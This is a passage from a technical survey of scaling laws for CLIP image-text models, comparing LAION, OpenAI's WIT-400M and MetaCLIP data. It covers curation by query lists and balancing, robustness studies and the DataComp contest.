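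The fit excludes most of the 29 runs. One of these is an L/14 trained for 34 billion samples on LAION-80M, which scored 64.8%, less than a B/32 that used a twelfth of the compute. The exponent therefore describes how accuracy improves when a team increases model size, data and training length together and uses its compute efficiently.

### The exponents

For ImageNet, the published formulas are $5.86\,C^{-0.11}$ for LAION and $23.18\,C^{-0.16}$ for WIT-400M, with $C$ in GMAC and the error as a fraction. The constants have little meaning by themselves, since 5.86 would be an error of 586% after a single GMAC of training. Cherti and colleagues compare the exponents, which work out as follows:

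| Zero-shot test | Exponent, LAION | Exponent, WIT-400M | Error removed by ten times the compute, LAION | The same, WIT-400M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | −0.11 | −0.16 | 22% | 31% |
| ImageNet robustness sets | −0.13 | −0.24 | 26% | 42% |
| Finding COCO photographs | −0.08 | −0.05 | 17% | 11% |
| Finding Flickr30K photographs | −0.19 | −0.10 | 35% | 21% |

The last two columns follow from the exponents. With LAION's exponent of −0.11, ten times the compute multiplies the error by 10^−0.11, or 0.776, a reduction of about 22%. A model with 30% error on ImageNet would drop to 23.3% if trained on LAION's data and to 20.8% if trained on OpenAI's WIT-400M. Halving the error would take about 550 times the compute on LAION and 76 times on WIT-400M.

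In retrieval the order reverses, and LAION's models improve faster on both collections. The error here is the share of queries whose correct match isn't among the top five results. It is already small on Flickr30K, so even a steep exponent adds few percentage points. H/14 finds 94.1% of the photographs, and ten times the compute would raise that to about 96%.

For models trained on LAION, error on the robustness sets falls with compute at nearly the same rate as error on ImageNet, which the researchers took as a sign that better ImageNet accuracy brings a matching gain in robustness. For OpenAI's models, trained on WIT-400M, it falls much faster than error on ImageNet. The odd results on ImageNet-A, where OpenAI's L/14 leads by 24 points, explain only part of this. On the other four robustness sets, the LAION-400M models go from an average of 2.5 points ahead of OpenAI's at B/32 to 4.2 points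 behind at L/14.

The researchers also fitted lines for models given some labelled training. With a linear classifier trained on all of ImageNet, the exponents are −0.12 for LAION and −0.18 for WIT-400M. This gap is about as large as in the zero-shot test, so class names can't be the whole reason for the difference in rates. On CIFAR-100, both exponents are −0.18. After joint fine-tuning on the eight tasks that zero-shot models find hard, the exponents are −0.13 for LAION and −0.22 for WIT-400M, again in OpenAI's favour.

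Performance isn't guaranteed to follow a power law in compute on every task. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) reports tests of OpenCLIP models from the same grid on four kinds of reasoning. More compute brought no improvement on spatial relations or the order of events. Counting improved, but reaching human performance would take several orders of magnitude more compute. On negation, the error stayed at around 87%. The 2022 exponents describe recognition and retrieval, for which web captions give a model plenty to learn from, and are of little use for predicting performance on these reasoning tasks.

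### When more data or longer training doesn't help

In several places in the table, increasing one quantity barely improves accuracy because another limits the model. Cherti and colleagues call these bottlenecks.

For B/32, the benefit of a larger dataset depends on training length. Moving from LAION-400M to LAION-2B raises accuracy by 0.2 points with 3 billion samples seen, lowers it by 0.7 with 13 billion, and raises it by 2.4 with 34 billion. Up to 13 billion samples, B/32 evidently learns about as much from seeing 400 million pairs up to 32 times as from seeing 2.32 billion pairs up to five or six times. Experiments that stopped at 13 billion samples, OpenAI's training length, would have shown no benefit from LAION-2B for this model.

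Differences in batch size exaggerate this pattern a little. At 13 billion samples, the LAION-400M run used batches of 86,016 and the LAION-2B run used 32,768. At 34 billion, the LAION-400M run used 32,768 and the LAION-2B run used 79,104. In the control runs, the larger batch raised B/32's accuracy by about half a point. Correcting for this changes LAION-2B's accuracy relative to LAION-400M's from −0.7 to about −0.2 points at 13 billion samples, and from 2.4 to about 1.9 points at 34 billion. This removes the apparent harm from extra data, but the bottleneck remains.

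The researchers write that neither B model benefits from the larger dataset at 3 or 13 billion samples, but B/16 gained 1.1 points on ImageNet at 13 billion. The batch sizes in that comparison differed (33,792 and 90,112), so the gain from the data itself may be closer to half a point.

The amount of data limits L/14 on retrieval as well as on ImageNet. Increasing the samples seen in training from 13 to 34 billion raised its COCO image retrieval by only 0.2 points on LAION-400M, compared with 1.9 points on LAION-2B. An exponent of −0.11 implies that this much extra compute should remove about 10% of the ImageNet error, but it removed 3% on LAION-400M and 8% on LAION-2B.

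Accuracy stops improving soonest on the smallest dataset, LAION-80M. A B/32 model trained on it scored 56.5% after 13 billion samples and 56.4% after 34 billion, or about 425 passes through the data.

These cases limit how useful the exponents are for planning. A team with a fixed set of 400 million pairs can't expect the error to follow the line in a longer run, because the line applies only when the data grows too.

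### Testing the predictions

Cherti and colleagues used the fitted line to predict the scores of models they hadn't trained. They predicted 79.1% on ImageNet for g/14 trained on LAION-2B with 34 billion samples, and 80.5% for the even larger G/14 with the same number of samples. Other members of the group later trained models similar to both.

The longer g/14 run reached 78.5%, according to a reply in a Hugging Face discussion opened by the user AlexWortega. That is 0.6 points below the line's prediction, not much more than the 0.4-point difference between two identical runs of B/32. But the run used only 1.5 times the compute of H/14, which had scored 78.0%, so the predicted gain over H/14 was 1.1 points, and the actual gain was about half that. Assuming that g/14 would match H/14 would have given an error of 0.5 points, about the same as the line's.

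bigG/14 is a harder case to judge because Wortsman changed the recipe, dropping image patches and averaging the weights of three models. The averaged model's 80.1% comes close to the prediction, but the prediction was for one ordinary model. The best single model scored 79.45%, a point too low. On COCO image retrieval the averaged model scored 74.9%, and the prediction was 75.7%.

The scaling law looks more accurate when runs are compared by compute instead of by model and samples. Assuming that training on half the patches roughly halves the arithmetic per sample, bigG/14 had used about 10¹³ GMAC in total when it scored 79.43%, after the first short run on whole images. The full g/14 run used almost exactly the same compute, for which the predicted accuracy is 79.1%. So bigG/14 did slightly better than predicted, perhaps because of its more efficient recipe, while g/14 did slightly worse.

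The two results don't refute the power law, but they are weak tests of it. Both models are within a factor of three of H/14 in compute, where almost any smooth curve through the existing points would give a similar answer. The researchers warned that extrapolation has limits and were confident only at scales close to those they had measured. Testing their boldest prediction, 81.9% for G/14 with 68 billion samples, would take nearly six times H/14's compute and about 29 passes through LAION-2B.

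### How far to trust the difference between the datasets

The WIT-400M line is fitted to only three vision transformers, because OpenAI released no others that the researchers could place on the same scale. Their ImageNet errors don't lie exactly on a straight line, since the slope is −0.14 between B/32 and B/16 and −0.18 between B/16 and L/14.

OpenAI also trained all three models for the same 12.8 billion samples, while LAION's line uses the best of several training lengths at each level of compute. Training length matters because, in the three-way comparison above, a briefly trained L/14 beat a B/16 that had used the same compute. OpenAI has published no such short run, so its small models may be further from the best accuracy achievable on WIT-400M with their compute. This would make OpenAI's line look too steep.

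The table makes it possible to check this by using only LAION-400M runs with the same three sizes and about 13 billion samples:

| | B/32 | B/16 | L/14 | Exponent from these three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, WIT-400M | 63.4% | 68.3% | 75.5% | −0.16 |
| LAION-400M | 63.2% | 67.0% | 73.1% | −0.13 |

This like-for-like comparison removes about a quarter of the gap between the published ImageNet exponents. The rest is too large to be noise like that seen in the repeated runs, since an error of 0.4 points in either L/14 score would change its exponent by less than 0.01. For the robustness sets and COCO, the same calculation with the B/32 and L/14 scores from Schuhmann and colleagues' earlier tests gives almost exactly the published exponents. The ordering of the two datasets therefore doesn't depend on how the researchers chose their points.

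Cherti and colleagues also added OpenAI's ResNets to the graphs. The ResNets showed the same pattern as OpenAI's vision transformers, improving faster with compute than the LAION models at classification and more slowly at retrieval. This makes it unlikely that the result is an accident of three particular models. However, all of OpenAI's models share one training set and one laboratory's methods, so adding the ResNets can't separate the effect of the data from that of the methods.

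The exact values of the exponents are less certain than their order, partly because the amount of repetition varied across the LAION runs. A run of 3 billion samples, at the bottom of LAION's range, goes through LAION-2B a little more than once, while H/14, at the top, went through it about 15 times. If a model learns less from repeated pairs than from new ones, the line will flatten towards the top for a reason unrelated to compute. The slope through the best runs does flatten, from −0.13 between the lowest-compute B/32 and the lowest-compute L/14 to −0.10 between that L/14 and H/14. OpenAI's three models all saw their pairs 32 times, so repetition can't have varied along OpenAI's line. Nezhurina, Porian and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets*, criticised the 2022 study for this repetition and for having only three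 training lengths.

Another possible cause of the flattening is an error floor. Under a pure power law, error falls towards zero as compute grows, but no model will classify every ImageNet photograph correctly, if only because some photographs fit more than one label. The usual fix is to add a constant, $E=\beta C^{\alpha}+E_{\infty}$, where $E_{\infty}$ is the error that no amount of compute removes. Nezhurina and colleagues later found that a curve with this constant predicted unseen runs better than one without it.

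Fitting an error floor changes the exponents a great deal. If the floor on ImageNet is set at 10% for illustration, the error above it falls from 32.6% to 12.0% between the lowest-compute B/32 run on LAION-2B and H/14, and the exponent over that range changes from −0.12 to −0.18. For OpenAI's models, the same floor changes the exponent from −0.16 to −0.25. WIT-400M still has the steeper slope, but both exponents have changed by more than the original difference between them. An exponent from a study that fits a floor therefore can't be compared with one from a study that doesn't.

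Imperfect tuning could also have flattened LAION's line. Cherti and colleagues searched for good settings only at smaller scales, then used those results and earlier work to choose settings for the larger runs. If the settings for H/14 were further from the best ones than those for B/32, part of the apparent effect of the data comes from having too little compute for tuning. OpenAI's models may have had the same problem, but outsiders can't check.

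The researchers published the exponents to two decimal places, without error ranges. For the full g/14 run, the printed formula gives 78.2%, not the 79.1% they predicted, so they must have used a more exact exponent, about −0.111. Rounding the exponent therefore shifts the forecast by 0.9 points, which is more than the forecast's actual error. For OpenAI's L/14, the printed formula gives 72.6%, nearly three points below the score used in the fit. Rounding matters even more for shallow slopes. A printed exponent of −0.05 could be anything from −0.045 to −0.055, so halving OpenAI's COCO retrieval error could take between 300,000 and 5 million times the starting compute.

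### What the researchers concluded and what they suspected

Cherti and colleagues concluded that error falls as a power of compute for models trained on LAION data, in zero-shot classification, retrieval, linear probing and fine-tuning. They also concluded that the rate depends on the task, and that neither LAION's models nor OpenAI's have the advantage on every task. Their measurements support both conclusions over the range they covered, though a curve that levels off above zero error may fit the same points better.

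"Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning" gives a less certain explanation for the different rates. In the abstract, the researchers "find" that the training distribution plays a key role, but in the introduction they only "hypothesize" that the dataset is responsible. The second wording is accurate, because they reached this explanation by elimination. The architectures were the same, the recipes were similar, and the control runs, which covered only ImageNet, suggested that batch size couldn't account for the gap there. They couldn't run the decisive experiment, training on WIT-400M with their own code.

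The researchers pointed to LAION's CLIP-score filter as another possible cause of these effects, besides the affinity to ImageNet that they suspected in OpenAI's data. The filter selects pairs by the similarity between image and text, which retrieval tests also measure, so it may have made the data better suited to retrieval. They proposed testing this by filtering the same crawl with a stronger model, such as L/14, and measuring the exponents again. They advised dataset builders to measure how models scale on a broad range of tasks before judging a dataset's quality.

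## Finding out what in the data causes the difference

Cherti and colleagues suggested that OpenAI's models did better on ImageNet because OpenAI used queries to collect its data, and that models trained on LAION did better at retrieval because LAION was filtered by CLIP score.

To test the explanation for classification, researchers could apply OpenAI's query list and cap to a public crawl and train models of several sizes with OpenAI's settings. If the explanation is right, ImageNet error should fall about as fast as it does for OpenAI's models. Repeating the experiment without the WordNet entries would show whether the overlap with ImageNet's class names matters. To test the explanation for retrieval, researchers would need to run the experiment that Cherti and colleagues proposed, applying different filters to the same crawl. Ideally, one version of the data would have no CLIP filter.

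A team working mostly at Meta carried out much of the query-list experiment, and its results bear on retrieval too.

### Rebuilding the query list

In *Demystifying CLIP Data*, Xu, Xie and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the list from the few sentences OpenAI had published about it, and named their method MetaCLIP.

| Source of entries | Number | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Words in English Wikipedia | 251,465 | At least 100 occurrences, as OpenAI stated |
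| Word pairs in Wikipedia | 100,646 | Pointwise mutual information above 30 (estimated) |
| WordNet | 86,654 | All entries, as OpenAI stated |
| Titles of Wikipedia articles | 61,235 | Page views above a threshold (estimated) |

Pointwise mutual information measures how much more often two words occur together than they would by chance. OpenAI never published its threshold, so the Meta team chose one that gave about 100,000 word pairs and filled the remaining places with article titles. OpenAI had picked titles by search volume, but the Meta team couldn't obtain those figures and used page views from 26 randomly chosen days instead.

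The selection then works as follows:

1. Collect English image-text pairs from Common Crawl. The team used 15 snapshots from January 2021 to January 2023.
2. Keep a pair if its text contains at least one entry from the list. About half of the English pairs pass, which left 1.6 billion.
3. Count how many texts match each entry.
4. Give each entry a selection probability. This is 1 for an entry with up to 20,000 matches, and 20,000 divided by the number of matches for any other entry.
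5. Go through the pairs one at a time and make a random draw for each entry that the text contains. Keep the pair if at least one entry selects it.

This produced 400 million pairs. None of the five steps uses the images or a trained model, though the team separately removed duplicates and unsafe images.

About 114,000 queries matched nothing, and only 16,000, or 3%, exceeded the cap. Those 16,000 accounted for roughly 95% of all matches, so the cap determines most of what ends up in the dataset even though it directly affects few queries.

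### A balancing example

A text contains 3.5 entries on average, and each gives it another chance of selection. If entry $k$ has $n_k$ matches in the whole pool, a pair survives with probability

$$P(\text{keep})=1-\prod_{k}\left(1-\min\left(1,\frac{20{,}000}{n_k}\right)\right)$$

where the product runs over the entries in its text. Xu and colleagues list the match counts for some entries: 54 million for "photo", 1 million for "street", 713,000 for "Tokyo" and 12,000 for "bandages". The captions below are invented, and the calculation considers only single-word entries.

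| Caption | Chance of selection through each entry | Chance of being kept |
|---|---|---|
| "photo" | photo 0.04% | 0.04% |
| "street photo" | street 2.0%, photo 0.04% | 2.0% |
| "photo of a street in Tokyo" | Tokyo 2.8%, street 2.0%, the other four words 0.1% together | 4.9% |
| "photo of bandages" | bandages 100% | 100% |

Balancing discards nearly all captions made up of common words and favours those that mention something rare. It also favours longer captions, since they tend to contain more entries.

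The algorithm selects about 20,000 captions through the word "photo", but many others that contain it, such as "photo of bandages", are selected through a rarer entry. The team's statement that only 20,000 texts containing "photo" remain among the 400 million is therefore not quite accurate. Keywords are distributed more evenly than in the raw web, but not uniformly. *The Benefits of Balance* (2024) describes this kind of curation as a single step of an iterative procedure that moves the distribution of keywords closer to uniform.

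### MetaCLIP against both datasets

The team trained with OpenAI's settings, including batches of 32,768 and 12.8 billion samples seen. It also tested OpenAI's and LAION's models again with its own copies of the test sets and OpenAI's prompts. LAION's models had used a different activation function and, for the larger two, slightly bigger batches, so the match with them is close but imperfect. These are the zero-shot results in percent:

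| | WIT-400M | LAION-400M | MetaCLIP, 400 million pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, B/32 | 63.4 | 62.9 | 65.5 |
| ImageNet, B/16 | 68.3 | 67.0 | 70.8 |
| ImageNet, L/14 | 75.5 | 72.7 | 76.2 |
| Average of 26 tasks, B/32 | 56.6 | 57.6 | 58.2 |
| Average of 26 tasks, B/16 | 59.6 | 60.4 | 61.1 |
| Average of 26 tasks, L/14 | 65.7 | 64.5 | 67.1 |

MetaCLIP's data gave the best ImageNet score at every model size. MetaCLIP reports a variation of about 0.1 points between repeated B/32 runs, so a two-point lead isn't chance. The 0.7-point lead over OpenAI's L/14 is less certain.

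Xu and colleagues didn't fit scaling exponents, but these can be estimated roughly, as before, from the three ImageNet scores in each column. They are about −0.16 for OpenAI, −0.12 for LAION and −0.15 for MetaCLIP. (LAION's was −0.13 with the slightly different scores in the previous section.) Using the unrounded exponents, MetaCLIP closes about two thirds of the gap between LAION's rate of improvement and OpenAI's. Three models are few for such an estimate, but the direction is the one the query-list explanation predicts.

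The team also measured how much each stage of the selection contributes, using B/32 and the same length of training throughout:

| Training data | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random pairs in any language (about 1.1 billion) | 54.1% |
| Random English pairs (400 million) | 57.4% |
| Pairs that match the list, unbalanced (400 million) | 60.8% |
| All pairs that match the list (1.6 billion) | 61.9% |
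| Pairs that match the list, balanced (400 million) | 65.5% |

Balancing raises the score more than matching does. Training on the balanced set also gives a score 3.6 points higher than training on the full pool it was drawn from, with only a quarter as many pairs. OpenAI's exact cap of 20,000 seems to matter little, because caps of 15,000 and 35,000 gave 65.5% and 65.4%.

The robustness sets provide more striking evidence. Schuhmann and colleagues could not explain why LAION's L/14 trailed OpenAI's by 24 points on ImageNet-A. In the Meta team's tests, LAION's model scores 46.5%, OpenAI's 70.7% and MetaCLIP's 66.4%, so selecting web pairs differently removes about 20 of those 24 points. On ObjectNet, LAION's model scores 59.7%, OpenAI's 68.9% and MetaCLIP's 69.2%.

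### Is it the list or the balance?

These results show that OpenAI's style of curation helps on ImageNet. They don't establish that it helps because the list contains ImageNet's classes, as an affinity to ImageNet would suggest. The team reports no run without WordNet, but other results offer some clues.

The list contains 703 of ImageNet's 998 distinct class names, but only 8 of 100 names in a test on aircraft models and 1 of 200 in a test on bird species. MetaCLIP's L/14 still beats OpenAI's by 9 points on aircraft (40.4% vs. 31.3%) and by almost 13 on birds (75.9% vs. 63.3%), which suggests that coverage of class names isn't the main cause of the difference. However, the list may contain parts of the missing names, such as a manufacturer or the general name of a bird.

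An even distribution of concepts better explains such broad gains. ImageNet's test set has 50 photographs of every class, however rare the class is on the web, so accuracy on rare classes counts as much as accuracy on common ones. Any method that shifts training towards rare concepts should therefore help on a test of this kind.

The contents of the list probably also matter. Xu and colleagues tried a list of the 500,000 most frequent terms in the captions and found it worked worse, though they give no scores. Its rarer entries included misspellings and other poor text, which balancing would have favoured. Removing words such as "photo" from the original list made almost no difference.

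Comparing MetaCLIP with LAION also mixes the effects of curation and crawl. When the team applied its method to CommonPool, the public collection of largely unfiltered pairs, a B/32 trained on the resulting billion pairs scored 65.4%, compared with 67.3% for one trained on a billion pairs from the team's own crawl. The researchers suspect that CommonPool's builders lost good pages by collecting only image addresses that begin with "http". Whatever the reason, the choice of crawl can change the score by about two points, which is a large part of MetaCLIP's 2.6-point lead over LAION for this model.

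MetaCLIP does not reproduce all of OpenAI's strengths either. Its L/14 model scores 61.7% on handwritten digits, compared with 76.4% for OpenAI's, and 32.4% on house numbers, compared with 52.8%. The cap is a likely cause. The entry "1" alone matched 47 million texts, so balancing discards most captions that contain digits and little else. For B/32, accuracy on handwritten digits was 58.2% with the unbalanced pool and 41.5% after balancing. Digit scores vary widely even between similar models, but these results suggest that WIT-400M contains something the reconstruction lacks, or that OpenAI treated numbers differently.

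### Retrieval without a CLIP filter

MetaCLIP's selection involves no CLIP score. If LAION's filter were the reason for its lead in retrieval, MetaCLIP should fall back to OpenAI's level. It doesn't:

| | WIT-400M | LAION-400M | MetaCLIP, 400 million pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, B/32 | 40.3 | 43.9 | 43.9 |
| COCO, L/14 | 46.4 | 51.3 | 51.9 |
| Flickr30K, B/32 | 68.8 | 70.2 | 70.1 |
| Flickr30K, L/14 | 75.1 | 78.9 | 79.8 |

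The scores come from another benchmark and can't be compared with the Recall@5 figures in earlier sections. MetaCLIP also improves at least as fast as LAION from B/32 to L/14. Its COCO score rises by 8.0 points, compared with 7.4 for LAION and 6.1 for OpenAI.

A web dataset can therefore have LAION's advantage in retrieval without a CLIP filter. The filter may still have helped LAION, since different methods can lead to the same score. Balancing, for instance, also improves the match between images and captions. Human raters scored how well the text fitted the image on a scale of 1 to 5, for 100 pairs from the balanced data and 100 from the unbalanced data. The average was 4.41 with balancing and 3.72 without.

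Alternatively, OpenAI's data may be the unusual one. LAION and MetaCLIP both used alt-text from across Common Crawl, while OpenAI's crawl covered only a few websites. If captions on those sites resemble the descriptions in COCO and Flickr30K less closely, OpenAI's models would lag in retrieval whatever filter the others used. Varying only the filter would distinguish between these explanations better than comparing three finished datasets.

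### The same images with and without captions

All these comparisons assume that the cause lies in the data and not in some feature of CLIP's training. For robustness, there is direct evidence from Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*. They used a measure called effective robustness. For a model $f$, it is

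$$\rho(f)=\text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f)-\beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{ImageNet}}(f)\big)$$

where $\beta$ gives the accuracy on the shifted test set that one would expect from a model trained on ImageNet with the same ImageNet accuracy. The LAION-trained B/32 described earlier, which scored 44.8% on drawings when the expected score was about 14%, has an effective robustness of roughly 31 points.

To test whether learning from captions produces this advantage, the researchers traced 463,622 of ImageNet's training images back to Flickr and recovered their original titles, descriptions and tags. They trained one ResNet-50 on these captions with CLIP's loss and another on the class labels as an ordinary classifier. The caption-trained model was less accurate on ImageNet (31.5% against 48.7%), but the two kinds of model followed roughly the same line on most of the shifted test sets. Neither was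 nearly as robust as OpenAI's CLIP. Starting from OpenAI's trained text encoder raised accuracy but did not add effective robustness.

They also ran the reverse test, removing most of the language from data that does produce robust models, the YFCC100M subset of about 15 million Flickr image-text pairs. They started from an image encoder trained with SimCLR, which learns to recognise two altered versions of the same picture and uses no text. They then trained it as a classifier on the 1.7 million images whose title or description named exactly one ImageNet class. The classifier's effective robustness was similar to that of a CLIP model trained on all the pairs. It reached 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted sets, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for the CLIP model.

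Testing over a hundred variations in the prompts did not explain CLIP's robustness, and neither did testing other contrastive methods trained on ImageNet. Earlier studies had found that training on a random part of a dataset lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged, which suggests that dataset size alone is not the cause. Fang and colleagues concluded that the training distribution is responsible, and that captions help mainly by making varied images easy to collect.

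The models were small and much less accurate than OpenAI's, so the conclusion depends on the same trends holding at larger scale. It also concerns the level of robustness, not how fast error falls with compute. Still, it is a reason to suspect the dataset first when two groups train the same architecture and get different patterns of results on the robustness sets.

### Mixing web sources

One possible cause of the difference is which websites the data comes from. In *Quality Not Quantity*, Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) trained ResNet-50 CLIP models on data from six sources: Flickr, LAION, the stock-photo site Shutterstock, the discussion site Reddit, Wikipedia, and Conceptual Captions, an earlier set of web images with alt-text. Each source supplied between 5 and 15 million image-text pairs.

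No source was best on every test set. Shutterstock led on ImageNet-Sketch and Reddit on ObjectNet, while LAION, Conceptual Captions and Shutterstock were well ahead of the rest on ImageNet-R. On ImageNet-V2, the six sources followed the same line. Training on data from different websites can therefore make models stronger on some test sets and weaker on others, as in the comparison between LAION and OpenAI.

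A model trained on 7.5 million Flickr pairs and 7.5 million LAION pairs had an effective robustness between those of models trained on either source alone. Using all 30 million pairs gave the same result, and changing the proportions moved the model smoothly from one source's line to the other's. Averaging the predictions of two separately trained models gave nearly the same line as training one model on the mixture.

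The researchers reproduced this behaviour in a simplified mathematical model with two classes. A vector $\theta$ represents the training data, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ represent two test sets, and $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$ measure how clearly each test set separates the classes. If one plots accuracy on test set 2 against accuracy on test set 1, on axes transformed to make the relation straight, the slope is

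$$\frac{\cos(\theta_2,\theta)\,\rho_2}{\cos(\theta_1,\theta)\,\rho_1}$$

The slope doesn't depend on the number of training samples, which agrees with the finding that more data of the same kind raises accuracy without changing effective robustness. Mixing two sources averages their vectors, so the resulting slope falls between the two original slopes.

Nguyen and colleagues used the same model to study LAION's filter. If unfiltered web data gives a slope of 0.5 and the filtering model has a slope of 0.8, where 1 means no loss on the shifted test set, then keeping the pairs that agree best with the filtering model gives a slope above 0.5 and at most 0.8. LAION's filter could therefore have passed on some of the robustness of OpenAI's model. The theorem requires OpenAI's model to be more robust than one trained on the unfiltered crawl, and the researchers noted that nobody had yet shown this.

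The theorem doesn't fit the results for drawings. LAION's B/32 scores 7 points higher on ImageNet-Sketch than the OpenAI model used to filter its data, though its ImageNet accuracy is slightly lower. According to the theorem, filtering can't make a new model better than the one that did the filtering. Either the theorem's simplified model leaves out something important, or the unfiltered web was already better for learning drawings than OpenAI's data. The second explanation is plausible because the crawl contains plenty of drawings.

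### Removing images that resemble the tests

The effect of such drawings is easier to test, because researchers can remove them from LAION and train again. Mayilvahanan and colleagues did this in the 2023 experiments described earlier. For each test image, they removed every LAION image that was more similar to it than the closest image in ImageNet's training set.

Applying this to six test sets at once removed 12.4 million images, about 6% of the data. The B/32's accuracy fell from 50.2% to 44.1% on ImageNet-Sketch and from 72.9% to 67.9% on ImageNet-R. It hardly changed on the sets of ordinary photographs, from 23.3% to 22.2% on ImageNet-A and from 44.0% to 44.4% on ObjectNet. LAION had contained few unusually close matches for those photographs. Similarity to the test images therefore explains part of LAION's success with drawings, but it does not explain OpenAI's lead on ImageNet-A.

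The researchers concluded that close matches aren't the main reason why CLIP handles drawings so much better than models trained on ImageNet. They raised the objection that their method removes sketches of dogs that resemble a test sketch of a dog but leaves sketches of cats. A model might still learn what sketches look like from the cat sketches and what dogs look like from photographs.

The group's next study largely confirmed the objection. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand and trained classifiers to separate photographs from "renditions" such as drawings, paintings and graphics. At least 6.4% of the supposedly cleaned dataset from 2023 turned out to be renditions, or around 11 million images. The researchers then assembled 57 million LAION images that were almost all photographs and trained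 B/32 models on these and on other sets of the same size:

| Training data (57 million images) | Average on photographs | Average on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 36.9% | 22.0% |
| Random LAION images | 37.6% | 40.7% |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 37.3% | 40.5% |

Without renditions in training, accuracy on renditions falls by almost half, while accuracy on photographs barely changes. Many of the test sets mixed the two kinds of image. After the researchers removed the photographs from the rendition tests, the gap widened, with accuracy at 17.8% without renditions in training and 39.6% with them. The relative loss was about the same for training sets from 4 to 57 million images, so the researchers expect it to persist at larger scales.

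The strict classifier recognised fewer than half of the photographs, so the photograph-only set could be less varied than LAION in other ways. This is unlikely to explain much of the lost accuracy, because adding renditions to the same photographs restores it (last row of the table). The two studies are compatible if CLIP needs training images in the same style as a test image but doesn't need a near copy of it.

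Renditions make up between 8% and 14% of LAION-400M after deduplication, by the classifiers' estimates. Outsiders can't count the renditions in WIT-400M, but if their share is smaller there, that could explain why LAION's B/32 does better on drawings.

### How often a concept appears

Balancing works by changing how often a model sees each concept. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) measured how closely this frequency is related to accuracy. They collected 4,029 concepts from the class names, captions and prompts of 27 test sets. For each concept, they counted the training pairs in LAION-400M and three smaller datasets where the caption mentioned it and an image-tagging model found it in the picture. They then compared the counts with the accuracy of ten CLIP models.

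Accuracy $A$ rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of frequency $f$, $A\approx a+b\log_{10}f$. Going from 100 examples to 1,000 raises accuracy about as much as going from 100,000 to a million. The pattern also held for retrieval, for models trained on artificial images and captions, and after the researchers removed the 50 million LAION images most similar to the tests.

This relation helps to explain why training on a quarter of the pairs can give better results than training on the full pool. Suppose a dataset has 10 million pairs about one common subject. Cutting them to a million lowers accuracy on that subject by $b$ points and makes room for 9 million other pairs. That is enough to take a thousand other subjects from 1,000 pairs to 10,000, which raises accuracy on each by $b$ points. MetaCLIP's cap adds no new pairs about rare subjects, but it has a similar effect in a run of fixed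 length because a pair with a rare entry comes up 32 times in training on the balanced set, compared with 8 times on the full pool.

The evidence from Udandarao and colleagues is mostly correlational, and rare concepts may also be harder to recognise, since an obscure snake resembles other snakes more than a bus resembles other vehicles. The Meta team's comparison is closer to an experiment, because it changed the concept frequencies while keeping the model and the training length fixed. After balancing, B/32's score rose from 50.8% to 63.4% on bird species and from 19.9% to 26.8% on aircraft. It fell from 77.0% to 70.7% on car models, perhaps because the web has so many captioned cars that the cap removed useful ones. Models trained on LAION, which sets no cap, also beat OpenAI's on cars.

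Concept frequency is unlikely to explain every difference between web datasets, because the same concepts tend to be common or rare across them. The correlation between LAION-400M's concept frequencies and those of the three smaller datasets ranges from 0.63 to 0.76. The researchers also built a test from 290 of the rarest concepts, and 40 CLIP models, including OpenAI's, scored up to 20 points lower on it than on ImageNet. OpenAI's curation evidently didn't solve the problem, though the gap was smaller for larger models.

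### How much each factor explains

The query list and cap are the best-supported explanation for the difference in classification. With L/14, they more than make up LAION's 2.8-point deficit on ImageNet, though some of that gain may come from the Meta team's crawl. Drawings in the training data account for nearly half of a small LAION model's accuracy on renditions, but almost none of its accuracy on photographs. Learning from captions instead of labels adds little or no robustness by itself. For retrieval, the CLIP filter may contribute to the difference, but these experiments don't show how much.

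These effects overlap, so adding them together doesn't fully explain the gap. Balancing simultaneously changes the mix of subjects, the length of captions and how well captions match the images. Several experiments also used only one small model, so they provide no evidence about scaling exponents.

Researchers outside OpenAI face a harder limit because they can experiment only with the open data. By adding a cap to that data, they can show that a cap is enough to make a model behave more like OpenAI's. To show that the cap caused OpenAI's results, someone would have to remove it from OpenAI's collection procedure and train again.

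## Building open datasets that match or beat the private one

Researchers who can't retrain CLIP on OpenAI's data can try to collect better data. LAION's lists are the most common replacement, according to the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), but several newer datasets produce more accurate models. *DataComp* (Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023) set up a contest for selecting web data, and *Data Filtering Networks* (Fang, Jose and colleagues, 2023) trained neural networks to select it. Their L/14 models processed as many samples during training as OpenAI's and scored 3.7 and 5.9 points higher on ImageNet, respectively. Both teams used ImageNet's training images when choosing their image-text pairs, so ImageNet scores are a less neutral measure of their data.

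### A contest in which only the data changes

DataComp is a machine-learning contest in which entrants choose the training pairs, whereas most contests fix the dataset and let entrants improve the model. The organisers' code trains a CLIP model on the chosen pairs with fixed settings, then tests it without further training on 38 tasks, including ImageNet, six related sets, retrieval, satellite images and tissue samples.

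Entrants can bring their own data or filter a shared collection called CommonPool. To build it, Gadre and colleagues extracted about 88 billion distinct combinations of image address and alt-text from Common Crawl snapshots of 2014 to 2022. They tried to download about 40 billion of the images and obtained 16.8 billion. They removed about 19% as unsafe and flagged about 3% as near-duplicates of test images, which left 13.1 billion. They then drew 12.8 billion of these pairs at random, blurred the faces, and published the result as a list of links. They did not apply a quality filter like LAION's.

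| Scale | Model | Pairs in the pool | Samples seen | Compute (GMAC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | B/32 | 12.8 million | 12.8 million | 9.5 × 10⁷ |
| Medium | B/32 | 128 million | 128 million | 9.5 × 10⁸ |
| Large | B/16 | 1.28 billion | 1.28 billion | 2.6 × 10¹⁰ |
| Extra large | L/14 | 12.8 billion | 12.8 billion | 1.1 × 10¹² |

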